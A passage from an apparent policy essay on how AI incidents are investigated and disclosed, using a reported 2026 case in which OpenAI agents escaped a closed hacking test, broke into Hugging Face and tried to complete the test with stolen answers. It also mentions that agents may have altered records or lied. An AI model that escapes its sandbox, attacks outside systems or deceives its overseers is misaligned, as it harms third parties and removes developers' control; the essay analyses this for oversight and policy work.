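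The photographs may be irrelevant, or they may show something investigators missed. The public can't tell which until the Bureau explains what it has examined. It could do that without naming a cause, for example by listing the aircraft systems it has tested and those it has ruled out. An AI investigator will face the same problem if a preliminary report reveals that an engineer switched off a filter. Readers will assume they know who was at fault long before anyone has established whether the engineer was following instructions.

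### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation of an AI incident so far relied only on one company's permission. On 29 July 2026, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to investigate how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face break-in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms unusually openly in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

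The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI twice invited them back to look at more data. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning and finished with about 1,300. OpenAI also gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

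The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added the last question, on whether the design of the test had contributed. It also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July.

Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private report to OpenAI. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI let them quote only 30 of these in the public version, and they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators changed some of the draft's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

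The investigators had one useful protection, a statement at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader can't see what is missing but knows that the investigators did not think it mattered. But this assurance covers only their conclusions on the seven questions, which left out much of what an accident board would want to know. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. They also did not address how the behaviour arose in training or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

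OpenAI's account of the warning signs in late May therefore remains largely untested. The outside investigators had access to its offices and staff, but the period they examined did not include the events of May, and their questions did not cover how the company handled them.

The investigators could not answer every question even within their scope. They did not know why many of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. They could not rule out that a few agents had altered records without anyone noticing, or that models other than the two they identified had played a small part. There was too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that the agents had lied.

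The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. The table compares that access with what METR and Redwood got.

| What METR says investigators need | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI had locked away |
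| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, since training was out of scope |

METR also accepts that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner. The report on this one came out 28 days after the agreement, whereas the Board took almost two years to investigate the Tesla crash.

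### Who controls the report

OpenAI was also free to speak during the investigation. One of the investigators recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, about a week after the investigation began, OpenAI revealed important details of the incident in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. On 26 August, OpenAI published its own report alongside the investigators' report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was not part of their task. A company that released information this way during an NTSB investigation would risk the penalties that Tesla and Boeing received.

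A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access that the NTSB gets, along with editorial independence. The criticism is a little harsh, since OpenAI had no duty to admit anyone and twice offered more access than it had promised. Wijk and colleagues call its cooperation a strong precedent.

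METR's work depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigations. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Refusing payment does not remove this conflict of interest, because an evaluator who wants to investigate the next incident still has reason to be tactful about this one.

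The NTSB publishes a company's proposed findings under the company's own name. Without any new law, an AI evaluator could similarly ask the developer to put its objections in a public appendix, and let the developer remove only material that would expose private data, trade secrets or a usable attack method. Readers could then see where the two disagreed, and the evaluator would have less reason to soften the main text.

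Evaluators who work permanently inside a developer might notice a problem before it becomes an incident. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to such "embedded" evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment. Access does not by itself give evaluators a right to publish. Even if an embedded evaluator had been at OpenAI in late May and had understood the agents' messages, the terms that METR and Redwood accepted would have let OpenAI remove the warning from any report because it was not yet public.

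A contract with embedded evaluators would need to specify what they may publish without the developer's consent, how long the developer can hold back the rest, and whether they may tell a regulator about a danger in the meantime. It should also let them announce that they have left. Otherwise a developer could end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding, and outsiders would still believe that independent evaluators were in place.

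### Investigators whom a company can't turn away

In a Guardian article summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Arnold and Llerena wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, they proposed that an investigation should begin only after a clearly defined trigger and cover only the incident, that certain confidential information should have legal protection, and that one agency should be in charge to avoid duplication.

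Such a body would also need rules on preserving evidence, because a subpoena for logs is useless if the developer has already deleted them. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report certain incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

In 2022 the United States set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together federal officials and security experts from private companies to review major cyber incidents. It had no subpoena power and relied on cooperation. Some of its members had a conflict of interest because they worked for competitors of the companies under review. Even so, in 2024 the board sharply criticised Microsoft's security after a foreign intrusion into the company's email service, which shows that a board that depends on cooperation can still embarrass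 a powerful company. But it had little protection from the government, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were reviewing Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

Senator Edward Markey has proposed a more powerful successor, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site covering the federal government, the board would have five members and no regulatory role. It could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings and recommendations. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. The bill would combine public reports on serious incidents with private channels for smaller ones, much as American aviation does.

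The proposal focuses on cybersecurity, which would leave gaps. It would presumably cover an agent's break-in at a power company but might not cover the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Arnold and Llerena's phrase "serious AI incidents" could cover both, but Congress would have to define it.

Cost is a weaker objection than it seems. Three people used $400,000 of computing over six days in METR and Redwood's investigation, but few incidents involve hundreds of agents, as that one did. Even at that price, the computing to analyse all 59 incidents in Manifold's public ledger would have cost less than $24 million. Salaries would be extra. A public board might struggle to hire people whom developers pay far more, but it could borrow specialists from developers, as the NTSB does from manufacturers.

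Borrowing specialists would be a bigger problem in AI than in aviation, because the best-qualified outsiders often work for a competitor. Under the NTSB's regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the Board may share one party's confidential information with other parties while protecting it as far as possible. OpenAI would be reluctant to let an Anthropic engineer see its training methods. An AI board might therefore have to rely on academics and evaluators, who would know less about the system than its maker does.

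Political control is the hardest problem. A board created by statute, with fixed terms for its members, would be harder to close than the Cyber Safety Review Board, which existed under an executive order. But the president appoints the members of the NTSB, which is a board of this kind, and a future Congress could cut a board's budget. A government that wants its AI companies to stay ahead might also prefer a slow investigation. Publishing the factual evidence early would limit the damage, because outsiders could continue the analysis if the board lost its members. Investigators outside government would also help for the same reason.

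A board would also have to decide how much to restrict what victims say publicly. If a board had followed the NTSB's rules in July 2026, it might have wanted both OpenAI and Hugging Face as parties, since each held evidence that the other lacked. Hugging Face would then have needed permission to publish its post-mortem. A better rule would restrict the developer under investigation and leave victims free to publish what they find in their own records.

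Even then, the board would have to report quickly. If it had followed India's timetable and issued a preliminary report 30 days after Hugging Face's first disclosure, the report would have appeared on 15 August. By then both companies had published their own accounts, and OpenAI had presented the incident at Black Hat.

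## Protection from courts, regulators and records requests

A promise of confidentiality doesn't bind a judge or a regulator, whether a developer promises an engineer that nobody outside the inquiry will read her interview or an outside evaluator signs a contract to keep the developer's logs private. In the United States, someone who receives a valid subpoena generally can't refuse it because of a private agreement, although a court may limit who else sees the material. Withholding a document altogether requires a legal rule that covers it. Two such rules apply in ordinary litigation, and legislatures in some fields have added protection for safety reports.

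### Privilege and work product

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. It can extend to a technical consultant whose help a lawyer needs to advise the client. Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. This protection is weaker because an opponent can sometimes overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no other reasonable way to get the equivalent. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, describe both as uncertain after a cyberattack. The company then investigates for both legal and technical reasons, and a judge has to decide which mattered more.

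Neither rule covers the underlying facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employee's conversation with the company's lawyers can be privileged, but an opponent may still ask the employee what happened. The privilege also belongs to the company. In the invented case, the developer's lawyers might interview the engineer who set up the faulty filter. The developer could later give the notes to prosecutors in the hope of lenient treatment, and she couldn't stop it. A promise to keep her interview permanently confidential therefore depends on the developer continuing to want to keep it.

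A company can also lose the privilege by sharing a document. Courts disagree about whether a company that shows privileged material to a regulator must then show it to the people suing it. Work-product protection usually survives sharing unless the document goes to an opponent. The risk of losing the privilege gives a developer a legal reason to send other developers less than its full account of a failure.

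### Why Capital One had to hand over its report

In March 2019 an intruder broke into the systems of the bank Capital One and accessed data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank identified the breach on 19 July and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day. On 24 July the bank and the law firm signed an agreement with Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate at the lawyers' direction and deliver its report to them first. Customers sued and asked for the report.

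The *In re Capital One* ruling of 25 June 2020, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, upheld a magistrate judge's order that the bank produce Mandiant's report. The only issue was whether the report was protected as work product. To qualify, Capital One had to show that a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, and that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without that prospect.

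Nobody disputed that a lawsuit was likely, but the bank failed on the other requirement. Mandiant had worked for it under contract since 2015, and an agreement from January 2019 already covered the same services after a breach, including a final report. The July agreement mainly changed who supervised the work. The bank first paid from a fund for "business critical" expenses and later relabelled the payments as legal.

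Capital One had also sent the report to its board, its outside auditor, four regulators and about 50 employees. According to Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel*, the magistrate judge accepted that sharing the report did not necessarily waive the protection, but took it as a sign that the bank wanted the report for business and regulatory reasons.

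Capital One had to give the report to the plaintiffs under a protective order, which restricts what they can do with it. The court did not make the report public, so complying with the ruling would not have broken a promise of confidentiality that covered only the press and competitors.

Capital One objected that the decision punished companies for planning ahead, because they would have to give up having an investigator on call or bring in an unfamiliar firm after a breach. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) records the judge's answer, in a footnote, that the bank could have used a different vendor, a different scope of work or a separate team. The judge was right on the law, but the bank had a point. An investigator who already knows the network will usually find the fault sooner, and the fault is easier to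 fix when 50 employees have read the report than when only three lawyers have.

AI developers could run into the same problem by following official advice. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance of October 2026 asks them to analyse root causes and prepare after-action reports. A developer that does this after every incident will find it hard to argue that it wrote a particular report because of a lawsuit. Evaluators who work permanently inside a developer would have a standing arrangement much like Mandiant's with Capital One.

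### What investigators stop writing down

To learn how such rulings affect investigations, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and at least two of the three researchers attended each one. One researcher took notes, because recording made people uncomfortable. They later sent participants a summary to check.

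None of the 23 lawyers encouraged investigators to write a final report in every case, and about half normally told them not to. One said his clients received written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25% now. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked him for a formal report less than 5% of the time. The lawyers were most willing to have a report written when the company had strong defences or nobody was likely to sue, so companies tend to have worse records of the incidents they could learn most from.

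When investigators do write a report, lawyers edit it closely. One lawyer's instructions were "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing over whether he could write that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers objected most to written recommendations, because if a client makes only three of nine proposed repairs, the victims of the next breach will ask why it didn't make the rest.

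Some of this caution is reasonable. One lawyer described a chief executive who thought intruders had entered through the IT director's computer, until timestamps showed the breach had started earlier. A written record of the first theory would have misled anyone who later obtained it. Many of the lawyers also thought it was enough to give clients recommendations orally. The investigators mostly disagreed, and one pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block. Staff who heard the recommendations may also leave, and those who stay find it harder to get money for a repair that no outside expert has recommended in writing.

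Regulators received little in writing either. One told the researchers that they asked for a report only half-heartedly because there usually wasn't one. A state insurance regulator had more success because it could threaten to revoke an insurer's licence. AI developers have no comparable licence, so an official who asks them to volunteer information is more likely to get it by phone than in a document.

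Interviews can't show how common these practices are or prove that Capital One caused them. The researchers didn't interview companies' own general counsel, and no one measured whether companies without written reports suffered more breaches afterwards. The researchers doubt that the lawsuits justify so much caution, since most cyberattacks never lead to one. They suspect that some law firms emphasise confidentiality partly because it keeps lawyers in charge.

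The study also contains evidence against a simple link between legal protection and candour. Courts rarely protect security tests that a company runs before a breach. When the health insurer Premera tried to withhold its audits from 2013 and 2014, a court called them normal business. Yet nearly everyone interviewed thought that the lack of protection had little effect on whether companies ran such tests, because preventing a breach matters much more to them than the small risk that a test will turn up in court. AI developers would probably keep testing models before release for the same reason. Companies have more reason to hold back in a report written after an incident, because by then a lawsuit is a real possibility and the benefit of writing everything down lies mostly in the future.

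### Florida opens the files

A legislature can protect safety reports directly, whether or not a lawyer was involved, but a later or higher-ranking law can remove that protection.

In 2004 Florida's voters amended the state constitution to give patients access to any records that a hospital makes or receives in the course of business about an "adverse medical incident". In 2005 Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which lets hospitals share reports of errors in confidence and keeps those reports out of lawsuits. The two laws conflicted when a family sued a Jacksonville hospital, alleging that its treatment had left a woman in need of constant care. The hospital released some incident records and withheld others under the federal Act. According to WFSU's *Jean Charles Jr., etc., et al., v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2016), the trial court ordered the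 hospital to release the withheld records, but an appeal court reversed that order.

In January 2017 the Florida Supreme Court sided with the family, holding that Congress had not meant the Act to block access to records that Florida's constitution makes available. The decisive point, according to Justia's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017), was that a hospital can't protect such records just by putting them in the federal reporting system.

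Holland & Knight (2017) wrote that the court had "sidestepped" the Supremacy Clause, the constitutional rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the hospital's appeal that October, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. Later that month, the Florida court went further in *Edwards v. Thomas* and allowed access to an outside expert review, even though it had been prepared for an expected lawsuit (Buchanan, *Florida Supreme Court Broadly Construes Constitutional Amendment*). Florida patients can therefore get some of the analysis as well as the facts.

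For AI, the first ruling matters more. If a state requires developers to keep certain logs or write an incident summary, a developer would be unwise to assume that sending the same material to a confidential federal or industry system will protect it from disclosure.

### Canada weighs the interests

In March 2015 an Air Canada flight landed short of the runway at Halifax in a snowstorm. Passengers sued the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer, the airport authority and others. Some parties wanted the cockpit voice recording held by Canada's Transportation Safety Board. Canadian law makes such recordings privileged but requires a judge to order their release if the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege in a particular case.

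In *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a judge's order to release a cockpit recording to those involved in a lawsuit, under confidentiality terms. The judge had listened to the recording in private and found that it was reliable and could fill gaps in what the pilots remembered. The Transportation Safety Board warned that pilots would speak less freely in the cockpit if the recording was released. The Court also held that the Board had no right to address the judge about the recording without the other parties present.

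The court decided the case under the statute's balancing test, so the promise to pilots had always included this exception. Canadian law also bars employers from using the recording against crew members in disciplinary proceedings. An engineer at an AI developer might accept a similar bargain, in which a judge could hear her interview but her manager couldn't use it to dismiss her. She would need to know about the exception before she spoke.

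The Canadian approach makes outcomes hard to predict. A judge weighs the need for evidence after an accident, when an injured person is in court but the pilots who might speak less freely in future are absent. Judges deciding one case at a time could order release each time and gradually weaken the privilege without ever deciding to end it.

### Nuclear operators keep their reports

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to study safety problems at their plants. The Institute voluntarily gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on the condition that the NRC would not release them without the Institute's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The NRC refused,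 citing an exemption for confidential commercial information.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the NRC. It held that commercial information given voluntarily to the government is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. For information the government compels, the court kept an older, stricter test, under which information was confidential only if disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information later.

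The campaigners feared that agencies and companies would agree to call reports voluntary to keep them secret. The court replied that the Freedom of Information Act doesn't require an agency to use its powers to make as much information public as possible. Even if that is right, an agency that relies on a company's goodwill still has a reason not to demand what it already receives in confidence.

The Supreme Court broadened the exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) by dropping the requirement of competitive harm. Information now qualifies at least when its owner keeps it private in practice and the government has promised to keep it private.

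An AI developer that reports voluntarily to a federal agency could rely on these cases whether or not an AI law exempts the report. But the cases protect a report only from public records requests, so a court or Congress could still demand it. Developers have also begun to publish incident accounts regularly, so someone requesting a report could argue that developers customarily release this kind of information. That argument would be stronger for a summary than for raw logs.

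### What the FTC and the states have demanded

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas about their safety incidents. PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* describes demands of more than 50 pages each, covering incident documents, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas but would not comment further, so these details come from a source who spoke to Axios. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the same source said the FTC planned to seek testimony from top executives.

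The FTC can issue a civil subpoena without finding wrongdoing or getting a court order, but if the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. A company can ask the FTC to narrow the subpoena and can withhold privileged documents if it lists them. Federal law exempts what the FTC collects this way from public records requests, though the FTC can give it to Congress or use it in a case. The FTC could therefore read a developer's full account of an incident without the public seeing it.

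The FTC also plans to subpoena third parties, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC has not named them. If one were an outside evaluator, its contract with the developer would give it little protection. For example, OpenAI's right to edit METR and Redwood's public report would not stop the FTC from demanding the fuller private report.

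Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day, each in its own state court, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. They allege mainly that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and exposed children and other vulnerable users to harm. These claims are unproven. OpenAI says it has introduced protections for different ages and will keep improving them.

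The complaints also cite cybersecurity incidents as evidence of poor risk management, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* This could help the plaintiffs obtain the incident files, because parties to a lawsuit can demand relevant documents. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at Hugging Face has little to do with a teenager's conversations with a chatbot. But the states also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values, and records of agents escaping their tests seem relevant to that request.

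Eight courts would rule separately on such a demand for a report, under privilege rules that vary by state. If OpenAI lost in any one of them, an opposing state would get a copy of the report, though a protective order could still stop that state from sharing it.

### What investors have to be told

Securities law requires companies to disclose some incidents even if no one requests the information. Under a rule that the SEC adopted in 2023, a public company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The US attorney general can postpone the report if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

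The company has to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business, but it doesn't have to explain the cause or give technical details that would hamper the repair. A developer could therefore comply and still keep almost all of its investigation confidential.

The rule also fits AI incidents awkwardly because it covers events that endanger a company's own systems or the information in them. If an AI agent breaks into another company, the victim clearly has such an event, but the agent's developer may not, unless the agent also got past the developer's own security. A public company could therefore have to announce the break-in while the developer had no matching duty.

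Anthropic filed a registration statement with the SEC in October 2026 for a planned public offering, according to a caption in Hoefer's article. The four-day rule applies once a company becomes subject to regular public reporting, which filing alone doesn't bring about. But the registration statement must itself describe the main risks to investors, who can sue if omitting something important makes the rest misleading.

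An internal incident memo can matter in a later lawsuit, as it did for Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network had exposed users' private data. Its legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would probably attract regulators' attention. Alphabet then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. After the Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw, shareholders sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court allowed much of the case to proceed. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

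By the same reasoning, a developer would take a risk if it told investors that its agents *could* break into outside systems when it knew they already had. Anthropic has published several such incidents, so the greater danger would be a serious one it had found but not yet disclosed. Its lawyers need to know about every incident that might be material before they can decide which ones are. If an inquiry is so confidential that its findings never reach them, the company's statements to investors could be wrong as a result.

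### Can the analysis stay closed if the facts are open?

The SEC's rule and the Upjohn decision both separate what happened from a company's analysis of why it happened. This suggests a compromise in which courts and the public get the facts, and investigators can discuss causes and mistakes in private. In the invented case, the accounting firm's lawyers could probably obtain a lot of information through an American court.

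| Material | Could the accounting firm's lawyers get it? |
|---|---|
| Logs of what the agent did | Probably |
| A test of the filter from before the break-in | Probably |
| What the engineer knew about the filter | Yes, by questioning her under oath |
| Her interview with the developer's technical staff | Probably, if no lawyer directed it |
| Her interview with the developer's lawyers | Probably not, unless the developer agrees |
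| A report on the cause | Only if the developer would have written much the same report without a lawsuit |

For decades, nuclear operators have had to report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which publishes those reports, while the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations keeps its own analyses private. The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, makes its analysis of a crash public, so engineers at every airline can learn from it, but federal law bars the use of its conclusion about the cause as evidence in a suit for damages. Plaintiffs can still use the investigators' factual reports and hire their own experts to explain them.

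Separating facts from analysis works less well when the facts are hard to use without the analysis. An accounting firm that had a few file names exposed would never pay for as much computing as METR and Redwood used on OpenAI's transcripts. Even with every log it was entitled to, the firm might not know why the agent had attacked its server.

An opponent might find it easier to overcome work-product protection when outsiders can't run the model involved. After an ordinary cyberattack, plaintiffs can rarely show a substantial need for the company's report, because their own expert can study the same logs. After the Hugging Face break-in, however, OpenAI locked away the main model involved. Someone without access to the model can't repeat the developer's experiments on it, so the developer's results may be the only ones available. A judge might not accept this argument, but it is stronger than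 the one most data breach victims can make.

Unprotected facts may also stay unknown. Logs expire, and an engineer questioned two years later may have forgotten who first saw the warning. A plaintiff can usually demand documents only if the lawsuit survives the early stages, and Schwarcz and colleagues note that few data-breach suits get that far.

Their proposed remedy would give companies a new privilege for their response to a cyberattack, whether or not they hired a lawyer. Companies would keep the privilege even if they shared the material with insurers, regulators or business partners. In exchange, they would have to publish standard information about what happened, which regulators and plaintiffs could use. For AI, that information would need to include when the first alert came and who received it. OpenAI disclosed the May warnings voluntarily and could have left them out under a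 narrower list of required facts.

Recommendations are the hardest part to classify as analysis or fact. If an investigator recommends replacing a filter after an incident, the recommendation is analysis of that incident. If the developer ignores it and another agent gets through the same filter, the recommendation becomes a fact about the second incident, because it shows that the developer knew about the problem. A permanent privilege for recommendations would protect companies that ignore their own investigators. The law could instead protect a recommendation in any lawsuit over the incident that prompted it, but let victims of a later incident with the same cause use it. Some lawyers would then go back to asking investigators not to make recommendations, so the law would also have to require developers to write them.

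## Reporting to governments in confidence

Some laws require a developer to report an incident to a government even without a subpoena. The official who receives the report can usually keep it from the public, but may be allowed to share it with a legislature, another agency or an allied government. Before relying on that confidentiality, a developer needs to know whether the law covers the incident and who else may see the report.

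### What each law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the start of 2027 (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). No federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers can voluntarily sign its Code of Practice, which explains how to comply.

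| | California | New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same definition | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Recipient | The Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | State authorities (in New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services) | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
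| Content | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Little more than a date and a brief summary | Under the code: the harm, the chain of events, the model, the response and an analysis of the cause |
| Protection from publication | Exempt from the state's public records law | Untested until the laws take effect | A duty of confidentiality under Article 78 |
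| Onward sharing | The governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies | Some state laws limit the sharing of developers' internal-use assessments | Among EU authorities; with other countries under confidentiality agreements |

The American reports contain so little that a developer can file one quickly, and a leaked copy would reveal little more than that something had happened. The EU asks for much more, but the developer sends it in stages, to a single recipient. Under the code, a developer sends an initial report by the deadline, updates it at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

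California's exemption stops journalists from getting a report through a records request, but it does much less to stop a legislator who has received the report from talking about it. Before passing a report on, state officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but they decide whether to share it.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets and investigations, and to ask only for data that they strictly need. They can still exchange information with one another and issue warnings. Anyone can request documents from the Commission under the EU's separate law on public access. The Commission may refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Like the Canadian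 rule on cockpit recordings, that exception makes it hard to promise a developer permanent secrecy.

### The Hugging Face break-in under the state definition

All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. In July, soon after OpenAI's first post, Arnold and Llerena examined whether the Hugging Face break-in met that definition.

Three of the categories require actual harm, and the break-in injured nobody. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the law counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The category for catastrophic risk requires more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

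The remaining category applies, even if no one is injured, when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in would have to meet all of these conditions.

The agents got around their restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which looks like deceiving the developer. But they may simply have used every means they had to solve the task. Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define if it depends on what an agent intended, and the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood later investigated that question.

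The part about controls or monitoring seems the easiest to satisfy, because OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and they exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach it.

The exception for tests arguably doesn't apply. The break-in happened during a test of hacking skill inside a closed environment, but as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.

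Arnold and Llerena consider catastrophic risk the hardest part of the definition to meet. An agent that can hack on its own could do more damage, but the same is true of most improvements in AI. The break-in injured nobody, cost relatively little, and was far from an event that kills 50 people. Someone could reply that agents had attacked a real company from start to finish without instructions, which is new evidence of risk. Both positions are reasonable because the definition doesn't specify a baseline for the increase in risk.

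As GovAI noted, California officials put the incident below the threshold, and Fischer and Presta say that no breakout so far has clearly met it. If so, California's confidential channel may not have received any compulsory reports about that summer's events.

A developer could get clearer protection for reporting a disaster than for voluntarily reporting a close call, because California's exemption protects reports of critical safety incidents. If officials think a close call doesn't qualify as one, the developer can't be sure that the exemption applies and might have to rely on more general protections for trade secrets or security information.

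Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that developers often can't apply the definition until they have investigated, because nobody can tell before then whether a model deceived its developer or whether the risk has increased. They would base the duty to report on how much the information could change a government's understanding of the risks, for instance because it was unexpected or showed a failure of security. This is an improvement, but it still relies on the developer to judge what is unexpected, and OpenAI's leaders failed to understand the warning signs in May. A plainer trigger would be an agent's unauthorised entry into someone else's system, which is often visible in logs. The SAFE proposal for an industry exchange already uses a similar trigger.

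### What OpenAI told Brussels

OpenAI still reported the break-in to the EU. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, and it made this public the next day, so the Commission can't have known much more than a day before the public. Anthropic informed the Commission at most about a week before its incident became public.

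Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover it, because it didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, violate fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Under the code, which OpenAI has signed, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI met that deadline easily.

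Whether the Act covers models still in testing is also disputed. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The article says this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

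The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and, after OpenAI's notice, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests, sent to developers that the Commission did not name, concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. A request to the provider of a general-purpose model must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

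By mid-October the Commission had decided that OpenAI and Anthropic had not volunteered enough information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports, citing a spokesperson, that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Commission had only asked for information and had found no breach of the Act, although some articles call this an investigation.

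The Commission has said publicly that it received notices and what it asked next, but has kept the companies' answers confidential. American bar regulators may do much the same once an allegation is publicly known. This balance is sensible because it lets outsiders know that someone is examining the incident without showing them the evidence.

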